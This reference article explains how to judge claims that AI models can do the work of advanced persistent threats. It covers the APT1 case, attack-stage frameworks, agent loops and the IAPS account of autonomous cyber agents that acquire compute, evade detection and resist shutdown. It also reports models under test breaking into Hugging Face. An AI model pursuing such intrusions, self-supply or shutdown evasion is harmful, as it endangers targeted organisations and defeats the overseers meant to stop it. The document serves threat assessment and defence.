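# Advanced persistent threat capability in frontier AI models, and how to judge claims about it

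## What an advanced persistent threat is, and how a language model carries out an intrusion

An advanced persistent threat (APT) is a skilled and well-resourced attacker that breaks into a chosen organisation's computer network, stays there and pursues its objective over months or years. The best-known APTs spy for governments. Since late 2025, AI developers, governments and security firms have described language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce text and code) as doing some or all of an APT group's work. Readers can judge these claims by comparing them with how human groups operate.

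### The definition and where it came from

The usual definition of an advanced persistent threat (APT) comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security guidance for federal agencies. NIST's glossary takes the wording from Special Publication 800-39, a guide to managing security risk. It defines an APT as an adversary with "sophisticated levels of expertise and significant resources" that can create openings for itself by cyber, physical and deceptive means. The adversary typically wants footholds inside the target's systems so that it can extract information, hamper the organisation's work or prepare to do either later. NIST also requires that the adversary pursues its aims repeatedly and for a long time, changes its methods when defenders resist, and is determined to keep up whatever "level of interaction" with the target those aims demand.

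Expertise and resources are separate requirements because a highly skilled individual may lack the necessary money, staff and servers. Repeated pursuit means that the attacker keeps trying after a blocked email or an eviction from the network. Adaptation is a response to what defenders do, so an attack on an unwatched network cannot demonstrate it. Maintaining interaction means that somebody has to stay in contact with the compromised machines, read what comes back and decide on the next step, as often as the objective requires. An intruder who has not yet stolen or broken anything can still qualify, because preparation for later harm is enough.

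The term "advanced persistent threat" came from the US Air Force. Greg Rattray, then a colonel in its information warfare centre, recalls in The CyberWire's *APT (noun)* (2021) that he coined it so his unit could hold unclassified talks with the service's main contractors about very sensitive intrusions. The phrase described what set these intrusions apart from one-off hacking. The programme's host, Rick Howard, adds that it stood in for Titan Rain, the then-classified code name for a series of Chinese espionage operations. Howard gives the usual date for the term, 2006. The security writer Richard Bejtlich did the same for years, but his *Greg Rattray Invented the Term Advanced Persistent Threat* (2020) reports that Rattray confirmed 2007 to him, and quotes a public post in which Rattray names that year. The better date is therefore 2007, though it rests on Rattray's memory alone.

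The phrase "advanced persistent threat" referred to particular people from the start. Bejtlich, a former Air Force intelligence officer, insisted on this in a 2010 post on his TaoSecurity blog, *What Is APT and What Does It Want?* In his reading, "advanced" means that the adversary can work across the whole range of intrusion, from a well-known public exploit (a program or method that takes advantage of a software flaw) to flaws it has researched itself. An advanced attacker may still use simple tools when they are enough. "Persistent" means that the adversary has a mission from someone and keeps working at it. "Threat" means that people are behind the attack, not just "a piece of mindless code". Bejtlich argued that most malware would be of little worry without a human to control the victim's machine and read the stolen data.

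In the comments under the post, Andrew Jaquith, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, objected that the term was confusing, that vendors would soon sell "anti-APT features", and that words such as sabotage and industrial theft were more precise. He had at first taken APT for a kind of malware himself. Usage has since loosened, and some writers apply the term to any group that lingers in a network, including criminals. The CyberWire advises people to name the specific group instead. Even in looser use, the term still implies a deliberately chosen target. Bruce Schneier points out in Schneier on Security's *Advanced Persistent Threat (APT)* that being better protected than one's neighbours doesn't help against an APT, because it wants a particular victim and won't move on to an easier one as an ordinary criminal would.

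A language model is code, but it can control a machine, read the data that comes back and choose what to do next. Bejtlich's definition of "threat" reserves these tasks for a human. The funding, mission and organisation still belong to whoever runs the model, so it makes little sense to call the model an APT. The claim to examine is that a model can do an APT's work. The definition suggests looking for skill, a complete chain of attack, duration, adaptation to defenders, autonomy and resources of the model's own.

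### APT1, a documented human operation

Mandiant's *APT1* (2013) is among the most detailed public accounts of such a group. Mandiant, an American firm that investigates break-ins, had tracked one espionage group's activity in its victims' networks since 2006. The firm counted 141 victim organisations in 20 industries, 115 of them in the United States. In January 2011, the group broke into at least 17 new organisations while continuing to steal from earlier victims.

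The group kept its access for an average of 356 days, based on 91 of the 141 victims. In the other 50 cases, the intrusion was still going on or Mandiant could not tell when it ended. The longest intrusion lasted at least 1,764 days, or four years and ten months. Both numbers are probably low because traces of the first break-in are often lost before anyone investigates, and the average leaves out intrusions that had not yet ended. The group was not active in each network every day. In one case, an intruder returned once a week for four weeks to take only the past week's emails.

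Most of the group's daily work was technically unremarkable. The group usually got in through spear phishing, which means sending deceptive emails written for a particular recipient. When one recipient replied that he was not sure a message was genuine, the group assured him within 20 minutes that it was. The intruders then installed a backdoor, a program that lets an outsider send orders to the machine. They had 42 families of backdoors that Mandiant believed to be their own, but they collected passwords mostly with publicly available tools and explored the network with commands built into the operating system. With a working password, they could move between machines much as a system administrator does, which made them hard to notice. They placed several backdoors in each network so that they would still have access if they lost one.

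Over two years, Mandiant saw the group set up at least 937 servers in 13 countries to control its victims' machines. Mandiant inferred that the group had at least dozens of human operators, and potentially hundreds, supported by linguists, malware authors, industry experts and IT staff. The group took 6.5 terabytes of compressed data from one organisation in ten months.

Mandiant concluded that the group was Unit 61398 of the Chinese army, though it allowed for one alternative it thought unlikely, that another well-resourced Chinese-speaking organisation was doing the same work from the same part of Shanghai. The Christian Science Monitor's *US security firm accuses Chinese military unit of cyber espionage* (2013) reports that China's Foreign Ministry called the report "groundless" and its Defence Ministry denied any involvement. Judging who was behind an attack is called attribution, and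 it can be wrong even when the account of the attack is accurate. For its account of the attack, Mandiant published more than 3,000 indicators of compromise, technical traces such as addresses and file fingerprints that other defenders can use to recognise the same attacker in their own networks.

### The stages of an intrusion

Two schemes for describing an intrusion recur in claims about AI. The older is the kill chain, which Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin of the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin adapted from military targeting doctrine in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (2011). It divides an intrusion into seven stages. Each stage depends on the one before, so a defender who blocks any stage stops that attempt.

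The other is ATT&CK, a public catalogue of behaviour seen in real attacks, which the American non-profit MITRE maintains. MITRE's definitions, quoted by TaoSecurity, describe a tactic as an attacker's short-term goal and a technique as a means of reaching it. Version 20, of 13 October 2026, has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for company networks, according to the release notes in MITRE's *Updates* (2026). Many published lists still show 14 tactics because they predate MITRE's April 2026 release, which split the tactic Defense Evasion in two. Stealth covers hiding within normal activity, and Defense Impairment covers disabling or weakening security controls, as D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28* explains.

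The table shows roughly how the two schemes correspond. The two new tactics don't have their own rows because an attacker may need them at any stage.

| Kill-chain stage | What the attacker gains | Nearest ATT&CK tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | A choice of target, and knowledge of its people and technology | Reconnaissance |
| Weaponization | A package that joins an exploit to remote-control software | Resource Development |
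| Delivery | A way for the package to reach the target, such as an email, a website or a USB stick | Initial Access |
| Exploitation | The attacker's code runs on a machine in the target network | Initial Access, Execution |
| Installation | A backdoor that keeps the access open | Persistence |
| Command and control | A channel for sending orders and receiving results | Command and Control |
| Actions on objectives | Wider access, and in the end stolen, altered or destroyed data | Privilege Escalation, Credential Access, Discovery, Lateral Movement, Collection, Exfiltration, Impact |

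In the last row, seven ATT&CK tactics fall into a single stage of the kill chain. One of them is lateral movement, which means going from one compromised machine or account to others in the same network. APT1 spent most of its year in a typical victim's network at this stage. A statement that a model "completed the kill chain" can therefore describe anything from stealing one file on the first machine to controlling the whole network.

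The word "persistence" has two meanings here. As an ATT&CK tactic, it means keeping access to a system through restarts, password changes and clean-up. In the definition of an APT, it also means pursuing an aim over a long time. A model that installs a backdoor in a ten-hour test has shown only the first kind of persistence.

Hutchins and colleagues also illustrate adaptation with an attacker who tries the same target three times in seven months. The December attempt uses a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it, but the defenders block the delivery and discover the flaw in the process. In March the attacker sends the same exploit in new packaging from new addresses and gets past the earlier detection. By June the defenders have protection at nearly every stage. They gain this advantage because attackers reuse tools and servers to avoid the cost of new ones, and everything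 they reuse can give them away. If a model makes new tools cheap, defenders lose part of that advantage, though servers still cost money and leave traces.

ATT&CK is more useful for describing what an attacker did than for judging how dangerous the attacker is. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) mapped a year of AI-enabled attacks that Anthropic had investigated to ATT&CK. They report patterns that challenge judging risk by an attacker's technical sophistication or by the number of different techniques. Version 20 of ATT&CK adds techniques that involve AI. It also adds a campaign that MITRE describes as an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure, though "AI-assisted" doesn't specify how much of the work the AI did.

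### How a language model becomes an attacker

By itself, a language model takes in text and returns text. To open a connection or log in to a server, it needs an agent framework, which is software that gives the model tools and memory and runs it in a loop so that it can take one action after another. The tools are ordinary programs, such as a command line, a web browser, a network scanner, and the software that penetration testers use when a client pays them to attack its systems.

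The framework sends the model an objective, a description of the tools and any notes from earlier work. The model replies with a request, such as to list the other machines it can reach from the current one. The framework runs the corresponding program and adds the output to the record of the session. The model then reads the updated record and writes its next request. The loop continues until the model reports that it has finished, the budget runs out or a human steps in.

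Such an agent differs from a computer worm or a script because it reads the results of its actions. A worm's programmer has to foresee every situation and write the response in advance. An agent can interpret an unexpected error message, perhaps wrongly, and try something else. In 2011 Hutchins and colleagues observed that APT malware needed manual control, and that intruders had their "hands on the keyboard" once the channel was open. An agent can take over this manual work. Much of what APT1's operators did by hand was work with text: composing emails, typing commands, reading the output and picking out documents worth stealing.

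Keeping an operation going for a long time is harder. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and a long operation produces far more than that. The framework has to shorten the record or save notes for later sessions, and the agent may repeat a failed attempt or lose track of a password if that information is left out. A framework can sustain a year-long intrusion without running continuously by starting a new session every week from saved notes, much as APT1's intruder came back for the week's emails. But somebody has to maintain the servers, accounts and notes between sessions.

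An attacker can also run many copies of one model at once. A trained model is a large file of numbers that stays the same while in use, so the same file can serve thousands of separate sessions, each with its own objective and record. One copy may study a target's staff while others try different machines and another assigns tasks and collects results. A group like APT1 has to recruit and train each additional operator, while an attacker with a model needs more computing power or a larger account with the company that hosts it. However, the copies tend to miss the same things, they can interfere with each other, and a hosting company that notices the misuse can shut them all off together. An attacker who runs a downloadable model on private hardware avoids the risk of a hosting company's shutdown but has to supply the hardware.

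The term "AI-driven attack" covers attacks with very different amounts of human involvement. A person may choose the target, rent the servers, write the framework, approve each dangerous step and correct the agent when it makes mistakes, or may do none of these after giving the first instruction.

### Terms used in tests

Most evidence about these agents comes from tests. Some tests use a cyber range, a simulated network built for testing attackers or defenders. On some ranges, the agent has to break in from outside. Others start from assumed compromise, meaning the attacker is already inside the network, so they don't test the first stages of the chain. Only some ranges have a security operations team, the people and systems that watch a network and respond to attacks.

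Testers often run a model without its safeguards, the refusals and filters that the public version has. The result then measures what the model can do, which can be well beyond what an ordinary customer could get from it. The result also depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance through better tools, clearer instructions, more attempts or a larger budget. A poor score after little elicitation is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

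## Turning the claim into statements that can be tested

The claim that a model acts as an APT can mean at least four things, which differ in how much of the operation people still carry out. Good evidence for one may be no evidence for another.

In the mildest version of the claim, the model assists a human group. It drafts deceptive emails, translates stolen documents or repairs a faulty tool while people plan and run the intrusion. A model that did some of the work of APT1's linguists and malware authors could lower such a group's costs or speed up its operations. Chat records can prove that a group used a model in this way, but they don't show that the model could run an intrusion.

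A model can also be a directed operator, which does most of a group's work while people choose the victims, supply the servers and step in at certain points. A developer may report the model's share of the work as a percentage of actions, but that doesn't show how important each action was. If ten of a campaign's thousand actions are decisions made by people, the model has done 99% of the work by this measure, but the campaign might have failed without those decisions.

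An autonomous intruder needs only a goal, such as copying a certain database. It studies the target, breaks in, finds the data and takes it without human help or correction. People still own the servers, pay the bills and decide whether to start another attack.

An independent threat actor sustains its own operation without human maintenance. It obtains money and computing power and replaces servers that defenders shut down. Its operator may have intended this or may have lost control of the system. This is the only case in which it makes sense to call the AI system itself the actor.

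These meanings can't simply be ranked from weakest to strongest. A model might be good at stealing computing power to keep itself running and still fail against a well-defended network. Another might be excellent at breaking into networks but stop running once its owner no longer pays for its computing power.

### The HACCA report

In March 2026, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, described the most demanding case in *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*. IAPS introduced the term HACCA for an AI system that can plan and carry out complex attacks on well-defended networks over weeks to months without continuous human oversight. It did not think any existing system could do this. A HACCA needs offensive skills to break into a network and stay there, and operational skills to keep itself supplied and running.

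IAPS defines how capable a HACCA must be using a five-level scale from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, that ranks operations by the people and money behind them. The bottom level is one amateur with up to $1,000 and several days. A HACCA has to match at least the middle level, which IAPS describes as ten experienced hackers working for several months with up to $1 million. IAPS gives the criminal groups Conti and REvil as examples of this level. The fourth level covers the standard work of leading state groups, with up to 100 people and $10 million for one operation. APT1, which had dozens or hundreds of operators, fits better there. IAPS also associates the fourth level and above with two typical APT abilities: finding and exploiting zero-days, and maintaining persistent access. A system could therefore qualify as a HACCA and still be less capable than the best-known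 APTs.

IAPS lists five "core tactics" that a HACCA, or the people behind it, would have to perform. The most basic is to establish and maintain infrastructure. IAPS expects the first capable models to need tens to hundreds of high-end AI chips. A large downloadable model takes up roughly 150 to 800 gigabytes, compared with under four megabytes for the 2017 WannaCry worm, so the model would usually run on outside machines and direct a small program in the victim's network. The copies of the model also need coordination, command and control. Copies that make their own decisions can disrupt each other's work or another operation by the same state, and IAPS leaves open how an operator would prevent this.

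Another tactic is to acquire computing power and money. IAPS cites tests in which agents could rent machines through a cloud company's software but failed its identity checks. It considers stolen cloud accounts a more likely source. A HACCA also has to evade detection and shutdown. IAPS expects avoiding shutdown to matter more, since an operation can survive discovery if some copies keep running. The last tactic is to adapt and become more capable, either by giving the model better tools and more copies or by training it further. IAPS thinks it implausible that a runaway system could gather enough computing power to train a more capable successor.

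The system has to perform fewer of these tactics itself if it is a tool than if it is an actor. A tool's operators can prepare the servers in advance and restore the system after a shutdown, although each intervention gives investigators another chance to identify them. IAPS thinks this risk may lead operators to leave more to the system. A HACCA becomes an actor if its operators can no longer direct, change or stop it. This could happen if the system pursues something they did not intend, an adversary hijacks it, or several agents interact in unforeseen ways. It would then need the full range of tactics, which is partly why IAPS considers such a loss of control unlikely with early HACCAs.

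IAPS treats sustained loss of control and a cyber operation that accidentally triggers a nuclear crisis as tail risks, meaning unlikely events with very serious consequences. Its seven recommendations cover understanding the threat, defending against it and deploying such systems responsibly. One asks governments to track operational skills as well as offensive ones. A developer that tests only hacking does not test the operational skills that make up half of the definition.

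### The 2028–2030 estimate and the faster trends of 2026

IAPS's rough guess, based on models' time horizons, is that HACCAs could become feasible between 2028 and 2030. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task. IAPS set the target at 192 hours, about a month of full-time work, and calculated how many times the time horizon would have to double to reach it.

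For software tasks, it used results from METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models. METR had measured a doubling time of about seven months and a horizon of 6 hours and 34 minutes for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. For cyber tasks, it used a doubling time of about eight months and a horizon of 1 hour and 20 minutes in mid-2025, both from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

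Later measurements point to faster growth. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) put it at roughly four months. The UK institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gave 4.2 months for METR's stricter horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. GPT-5.2's horizon at that reliability was only 55 minutes, according to IAPS. The last three rows of the table apply these growth rates to GPT-5.2's results.

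| Starting point | Success rate | Doubling time | Doublings needed | 192 hours reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 6 h 34 min | 50% | 7 months (IAPS) | 4.9 | Late 2028 |
| Cyber, 1 h 20 min | 50% | 8 months (IAPS) | 7.2 | Second quarter of 2030 |
| Software, 6 h 34 min | 50% | 89 days (METR) | 4.9 | Early 2027 |
| Software, 6 h 34 min | 50% | 4 months (Anthropic) | 4.9 | Mid-2027 |
| Software, 55 min | 80% | 4.2 months (UK institute) | 7.7 | Second half of 2028 |

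The newer rates bring the early end of the estimate forward by more than a year, but only if a 50% success rate is enough. IAPS doubts that it is for steps an attacker can try only once, such as taking data out of a closely watched network. At 80% reliability, even the fast trend puts the estimate back at 2028. For steps an attacker can repeat unnoticed, such as developing an exploit on its own machines, a low success rate may be enough if each attempt takes few resources.

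The trend is also hard to check near the target. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) treats measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, and the 192-hour target is twelve times that. A month may also be too low a target. If a HACCA needed a six-month horizon, IAPS's rates would give dates from 2030 to early 2032.

The largest assumption is that the test tasks represent the work a HACCA would do. IAPS names three abilities that the tests leave out: staying hidden for a long time, coordinating many agents, and changing strategy against an opponent. If a HACCA needs all of them, it won't exist until the slowest-growing one is good enough, and we can't tell when that will be from faster progress in software. A developer who claims this level at the end of 2026 therefore needs direct evidence rather than a trend.

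### Six criteria

The claim can be broken into six criteria, drawn from two definitions. The NIST definition of an APT supplies five: skill, resources of its own, duration, adaptation to defenders and, if the model itself does the interacting, autonomy. The IAPS definition adds a complete attack chain, because it requires a system to run an attack from end to end. It also defines autonomy more precisely, as the absence of continuous oversight, and names specific resources, such as servers and money. The six criteria are this reference's own working list, not one set out by NIST or IAPS.

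| Criterion | What would meet it | What would count against it | Weaker claim mistaken for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Success against well-maintained systems that are new to the model | Success only against old, known flaws or exercises with published solutions | The model solves hacking puzzles |
| Complete chain | One run from outside the network to the objective | Testers start the model inside, hand it a password or add up separate successes | The model can perform every stage |
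| Duration | Weeks of access and continued work towards the aim | The run ends within hours, or the model loses track of earlier findings | The model installed a backdoor |
| Adaptation to defenders | Defenders respond, and the model changes its approach and continues | Nobody watches the network, or nobody acts on the alarms | The model recovered from an error |
| Autonomy | After setting the goal, people do nothing that affects the outcome | People pick targets midway, correct mistakes or restart failed runs | The model carried out most of the actions |
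| Own means | The model obtains and replaces its servers, accounts, money and computing power | An operator or tester provides them | The model uses its resources well |

APT1 used ordinary tools, so a model's use of them is not evidence that it lacks skill. The difficulty of the target is better evidence. In many hacking puzzles, the model attacks a single machine in a few steps, so even a perfect score does not show whether it could combine those steps across a network.

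Adaptation is easy to overstate because agents constantly adjust to what they see. A model that tries another password after a rejection has adapted, but only to a login page. NIST's condition requires adapting to defenders who are trying to remove the attacker and may learn from its last attempt.

The best evidence about autonomy is a complete log of what people did during the operation, including runs they abandoned. Without it, a developer can start fifty runs, stop those that go wrong and present the best one as unaided work.

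NIST's definition requires an APT to have resources, but the APT doesn't have to earn them itself. APT1 probably got its budget from a state, and a model working for such a group could get its servers the same way. A model therefore needs its own means only if it is claimed to be an independent threat actor, which has to meet all six criteria. An autonomous intruder needs skill, the complete chain and autonomy, and a fair comparison with an APT also requires duration and adaptation. A directed operator can fall short on autonomy but otherwise do the work of an APT. An assistant needs only the skill for its task.

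### Two other yardsticks

*AI Malware*, by the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, sets out a ready-made scale, the five-level AI Malware Maturity Model (AIM3). At Level 1, Experimenting, people build prototypes. At Level 2, Adopting, attackers use AI for familiar tasks such as writing phishing emails. At Level 3, Optimizing, AI is part of the attack itself, for instance by generating commands on a victim's machine. At Level 4, Transforming, an AI system plans several steps and uses tools with a person in the loop. At Level 5, Scaling, attackers build systems that manage whole campaigns with no human oversight.

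Recorded Future placed nearly all the public cases up to late 2025 at Levels 1 to 3. It placed one espionage campaign, reported by Anthropic, at Level 4, but called that case highly contested. It found no verified case at Level 5. The company sells threat intelligence and would gain from alarm, so its restraint is somewhat more credible.

AIM3 is useful for correcting exaggerated headlines, but each level combines several questions. PROMPTFLUX, a program that uses Google's Gemini model to rewrite its own code, is at Level 1 because it was an experiment, although its method is more ambitious than the email-writing of Level 2. "AI-native" attack frameworks emerge at Level 4, yet Recorded Future puts Villager at Level 3 while describing it as an AI-native framework for penetration testing.

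A system can reach the top level of AIM3 without the stealth or long pursuit that people associate with an APT. In July 2026, models under test at OpenAI broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* placed the models at the highest level of autonomy, but described the operation as noisy and failure-prone and reported no evidence of an independent malicious objective. An AIM3 level is therefore some evidence about a system's autonomy, but very little about its duration, adaptation or own means.

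Another way to judge the claim is to ask how much work an APT operation takes. In a 2023 study, a research fellow roughly estimated this from the SolarWinds operation of 2019–2020, in which attackers linked to the Russian state hid malicious code in a software company's updates. Technology executives had told the US Senate that at least 1,000 engineers were involved. The fellow thought the executives had reason to exaggerate and assumed 200 people working 40 hours a week for eight weeks, or 64,000 hours. The fellow guessed that building a server network like APT1's might take another 10,000 hours or more. The study's lower bound for an attack on a high-value target is 10,000 hours.

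The fellow then calculated how long an AI system would need for that work:

T = W / (N × V × F)

T is the duration of the attack in hours and W is the human labour it requires. N is the number of copies of the model, V is their speed compared with a person, and F is the share of their actions that serve the attack. F is included because the system in the study's scenario attacks in secret while doing its official job. With 100 copies at five times human speed and 1% of their actions, 10,000 hours of work takes 2,000 hours, or about twelve weeks. One of the study's published examples wrongly lists 100 hours for the same work by ten copies at ten times human speed, again with 1% of their actions. The correct figure is 10,000 hours.

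An attacker who runs the model on purpose doesn't need to hide the work behind an official job, so F becomes 1 and the twelve weeks shrink to 20 hours, which is implausibly short for an APT operation. The formula assumes that the copies have human-like skills and can divide the work perfectly. But many steps depend on the result of the one before, and IAPS expects extra copies to help far less with those. Some of the time is also spent waiting for an employee to open an email or for next week's messages to arrive.

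The labour estimate is more useful as a check on scale. Ten hackers working full time for three months, a modest reading of IAPS's minimum for a HACCA, put in about 5,200 hours. Even the lower bound for an APT attack is 52 times the 192-hour task in IAPS's forecast. Many copies of a model could share that work, but something has to divide it up, pass findings between the parts and notice mistakes, which a test of single long tasks doesn't measure.

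### One sentence, six statements

If a developer claims that its model "operates at the level of an APT," it first has to say which of the four meanings it intends. The strongest is that the model is an independent threat actor. That claim can be split into six statements, each of which a test could prove false. The numbers in them are illustrative, and a developer could defend different ones if it set them before testing.

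1. Skill: with safeguards off, the model breaks into at least seven of ten company networks that run up-to-date software and that it did not meet in training.
2. Complete chain: starting outside the network with only the organisation's name, it reaches and copies a specified set of files in at least half of 20 runs.
3. Duration: thirty days after getting in, it still has access and is still collecting new material, although the machines have restarted and users have changed their passwords.
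4. Adaptation to defenders: a security operations team with normal tools and staffing removes it from the network, and it returns by another route and resumes its task.
5. Autonomy: people give it one instruction at the start and nothing more, and outside reviewers can check this in a full log of every run.
6. Own means: in a closed simulation with its own markets and identity checks, it obtains the servers and computing power it needs and replaces them when the testers take them away.

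A developer that uses the claim to mean an autonomous intruder can drop the last statement if it says who supplies the servers. A developer with evidence only for skill, the complete chain and autonomy could truthfully announce that the model "can break into an undefended test network and steal data without help".

To support the original claim, at least one test has to combine the complete chain, duration and adaptation in a single run. An APT has to stay in the network and make progress in the same operation, while defenders are looking for it. A model might pass separate tests without being able to do this, for example by finishing the chain quickly but noisily in one test and lasting thirty days in another by doing almost nothing.

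## What each kind of evidence can show

When a developer announces that its model has passed the combined test just described, the evidence may be only a sentence in a press release, or it may include a published test, an outside laboratory's results or a real break-in that the victim has confirmed. This reference sorts such evidence into four grades.

### Four grades of evidence

| Grade | What a reader has | What would raise it |
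|---|---|---|
| Asserted | A statement, without the method or data to check it | The developer publishes its method: the target, the model's tools and budget, any human help, the number of runs and all the results |
| Shown by the developer | A test or investigation that the developer ran and interpreted itself | Outsiders get access to the model, choose or inspect the tasks and publish what they find |
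| Shown by an outside tester | Results from people who don't work for the developer | The same ability appears in a real attack, and other people can match the traces or the victim confirms it |
| Observed in a real operation with independent traces | An intrusion that at least two parties can document separately | More victims come forward, or logs show what the model and the people each did |

A published method lets other people look for mistakes and repeat the test, though it doesn't make the result true. What an outside test can show depends on the tester's access. Someone who has the public version for three days, with its safeguards on, can't find out as much as someone who has the unrestricted model for two months. It also matters who chose the tasks, and whether the developer could stop the tester from publishing.

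A company's report of a real attack is graded like a developer's report of its own test. It stays in one of the two lower grades until another organisation finds matching traces or the victim confirms what happened. News articles that repeat the report don't raise the grade, because they all rely on it.

Each grade applies to one statement, so a single report can contain statements with different grades. Traces in a victim's network can confirm that somebody stole files, but they usually can't show whether a person or a model chose the commands, because the commands look the same either way. The company that hosts the model has the record of what the model received and did. The claim that files were stolen may therefore get the highest grade, while the claim about the model's share of the work is only "shown by the developer". Judging autonomy requires both sets of records.

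The highest grade of evidence isn't the best for every question either. A real operation proves that an attack worked at least once against an actual defender, but it doesn't show how often similar attacks fail, since most failures never become public. A test with 20 counted runs can give a rough estimate of the failure rate.

### How analysts state confidence

Companies that report attacks borrow much of their vocabulary from government intelligence. In the United States, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the intelligence agencies, sets the rules for that vocabulary. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as ICD 203, assigns a probability range to each of seven phrases: almost no chance (1–5%), very unlikely (5–20%), unlikely (20–45%), roughly even chance (45–55%), likely (55–80%), very likely (80–95%) and almost certain (95–99%).

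Confidence is separate from probability. It describes how good the basis for a judgement is, including the quality and quantity of the sources. ICD 203 forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. An analyst might write: "The intruder probably used a language model. Our confidence in this judgement is low, because we have only part of the logs."

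ODNI also requires analysts to describe a source's access, motives and possible bias, to distinguish evidence from assumptions, and to consider other explanations. These rules work well for claims about AI. For example, an analyst may observe that an account sent thousands of requests in an hour, but would only be inferring that no person was directing them, since a person could have written an ordinary script to send them.

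However, researchers at the National Intelligence University, which trains US intelligence staff, pointed out in a paper from about 2019 that ICD 203 had never defined the confidence levels. Most agencies used "high", "moderate" and "low" but disagreed on the criteria. All of them stressed the quality of the sources, and some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. Most intelligence products seemed to end up at "moderate".

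Private firms can define "high confidence" as they choose, so the term means little until a firm explains it. The security company Sophos generally uses it for judgements based on consistent, high-quality reporting from multiple sources, with few gaps or assumptions, but warns that such judgements can still be wrong. Even a detailed account by an AI developer of misuse on its own service would have trouble meeting that definition without outside confirmation.

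Governments are often no more open. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, a German think tank, studied official statements that blamed a state for a cyber operation. Only some mentioned evidence, and few included a level of confidence or likelihood. Outsiders can't assess a government's secret evidence, even if it is excellent.

### How analysts grade sources

Intelligence services have used the Admiralty code since the 1940s to grade a source and its information separately. A letter stands for the source's reliability and a number for the credibility of each piece of information.

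| Source | Information |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: reliability cannot be judged | 6: truth cannot be judged |

Murstad and O'Connor, in *Enhance your Cyber Threat Intelligence with the Admiralty System*, apply the code to reports of cyberattacks. A report that attackers are exploiting a zero-day gets A1 if it comes from a security firm with a long record of accuracy and other trusted sources confirm it. An unconfirmed claim that somebody has hacked a large bank gets E4 if it comes from a social media account that is usually wrong. They add that a source's A rating on one topic doesn't carry over to another.

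This is useful with AI developers, who know a lot about some parts of an attack and little about others. A developer can see what an account asked its model to do, and might get a B for reliability when describing those requests. If the same developer has never before named the government behind an attack, its reliability on that question is F. No claim can get a 1 if a single company is the only source for it.

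It is hard to keep the letter and the number apart. Studies have found that people who assign the grades tend to give both the same rank, and that analysts judge mixed combinations such as A5 less consistently. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) later had 74 intelligence analysts and 175 non-experts judge information that carried different combinations of the two grades. A well-known AI company's reputation could raise the grade of a claim that nobody else has checked.

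### What a report of an attack contains

In a full report, investigators describe the victims, the dates and the stages of the intrusion, usually with the matching ATT&CK techniques. They also describe the attacker's tools and servers, list indicators of compromise, and say who they think was responsible and how sure they are. Mandiant's report on APT1 had nearly all of this. Each part gives somebody something to check; a hosting company, for example, can look up the servers.

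A report on an AI-run attack needs the same details as any other cyberattack report, including indicators of compromise. Critics faulted Anthropic's November 2025 report on the espionage group it calls GTG-1002 for leaving these out. A report on an AI-run attack also needs to cover, above all, which model the attacker used, in what agent framework, and what people did during the operation.

To judge who was behind an attack, the security specialist Zeltser suggests weighing six signals: the victim, the apparent reason for choosing it, the attacker's working methods, the tools, traces of identity and the infrastructure. Language models may make the methods and tools less informative. According to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, Anthropic argued in September 2026 that sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind an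 operation. It cited campaigns run separately by a lone activist, scattered criminals and a state espionage operator, each of which would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. The argument is based on one company's view of its own users. If it is right, an attack that looks advanced is weaker evidence of an APT than it used to be.

### What the 832 banned accounts showed

Counting how many techniques from the ATT&CK catalogue an attacker uses also appears to be a poor way to judge skill, based on Anthropic's own data. Guru and colleagues examined 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each account had done with Claude, Anthropic's model, and matched the summaries to ATT&CK, which gave 13,873 observations.

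The least skilled users used about 16 different techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, according to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026). That difference is too small to tell the two groups apart. GTG-1002 used 30, but several accounts that Anthropic rated as low-risk used more.

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. Up to 35 points were for the user's intent, skill and attempts to avoid detection, up to 35 for how much the model and its interface could contribute, and up to 30 for actual or potential harm. The number of techniques had a correlation of only 0.27 with this score, so it accounts for about 7% of the variation (0.27 squared). Skill had a similarly weak correlation of 0.28 with the rest of the score. The interface didn't distinguish the accounts either, since 80% used Claude Code,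 Anthropic's programming agent.

The stage of the attack was more informative. Two thirds of the accounts used Claude to write malware, so one can infer little about any one account from that. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement, and their average score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. Some techniques, including stealing stored passwords and installing backdoors on web servers, were three to five times as common in the highest-risk accounts as in the rest. Guru and colleagues expect these differences to fade as more users take up the later stages. They think the agent framework will be a more lasting sign, especially whether it lets the model link the stages of an attack by itself. Most of the evidence for that comes from one case, GTG-1002.

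Some of these results depend on how Anthropic measured them. Claude itself graded the users' skill from their prompts and tools, so an expert who made short, simple requests might have received a low grade. Lateral movement is among the most heavily weighted activities in the risk score, which may partly explain its link with high scores. The technique count covers only what people asked Claude for, so it might be low for an APT that already has its own tools.

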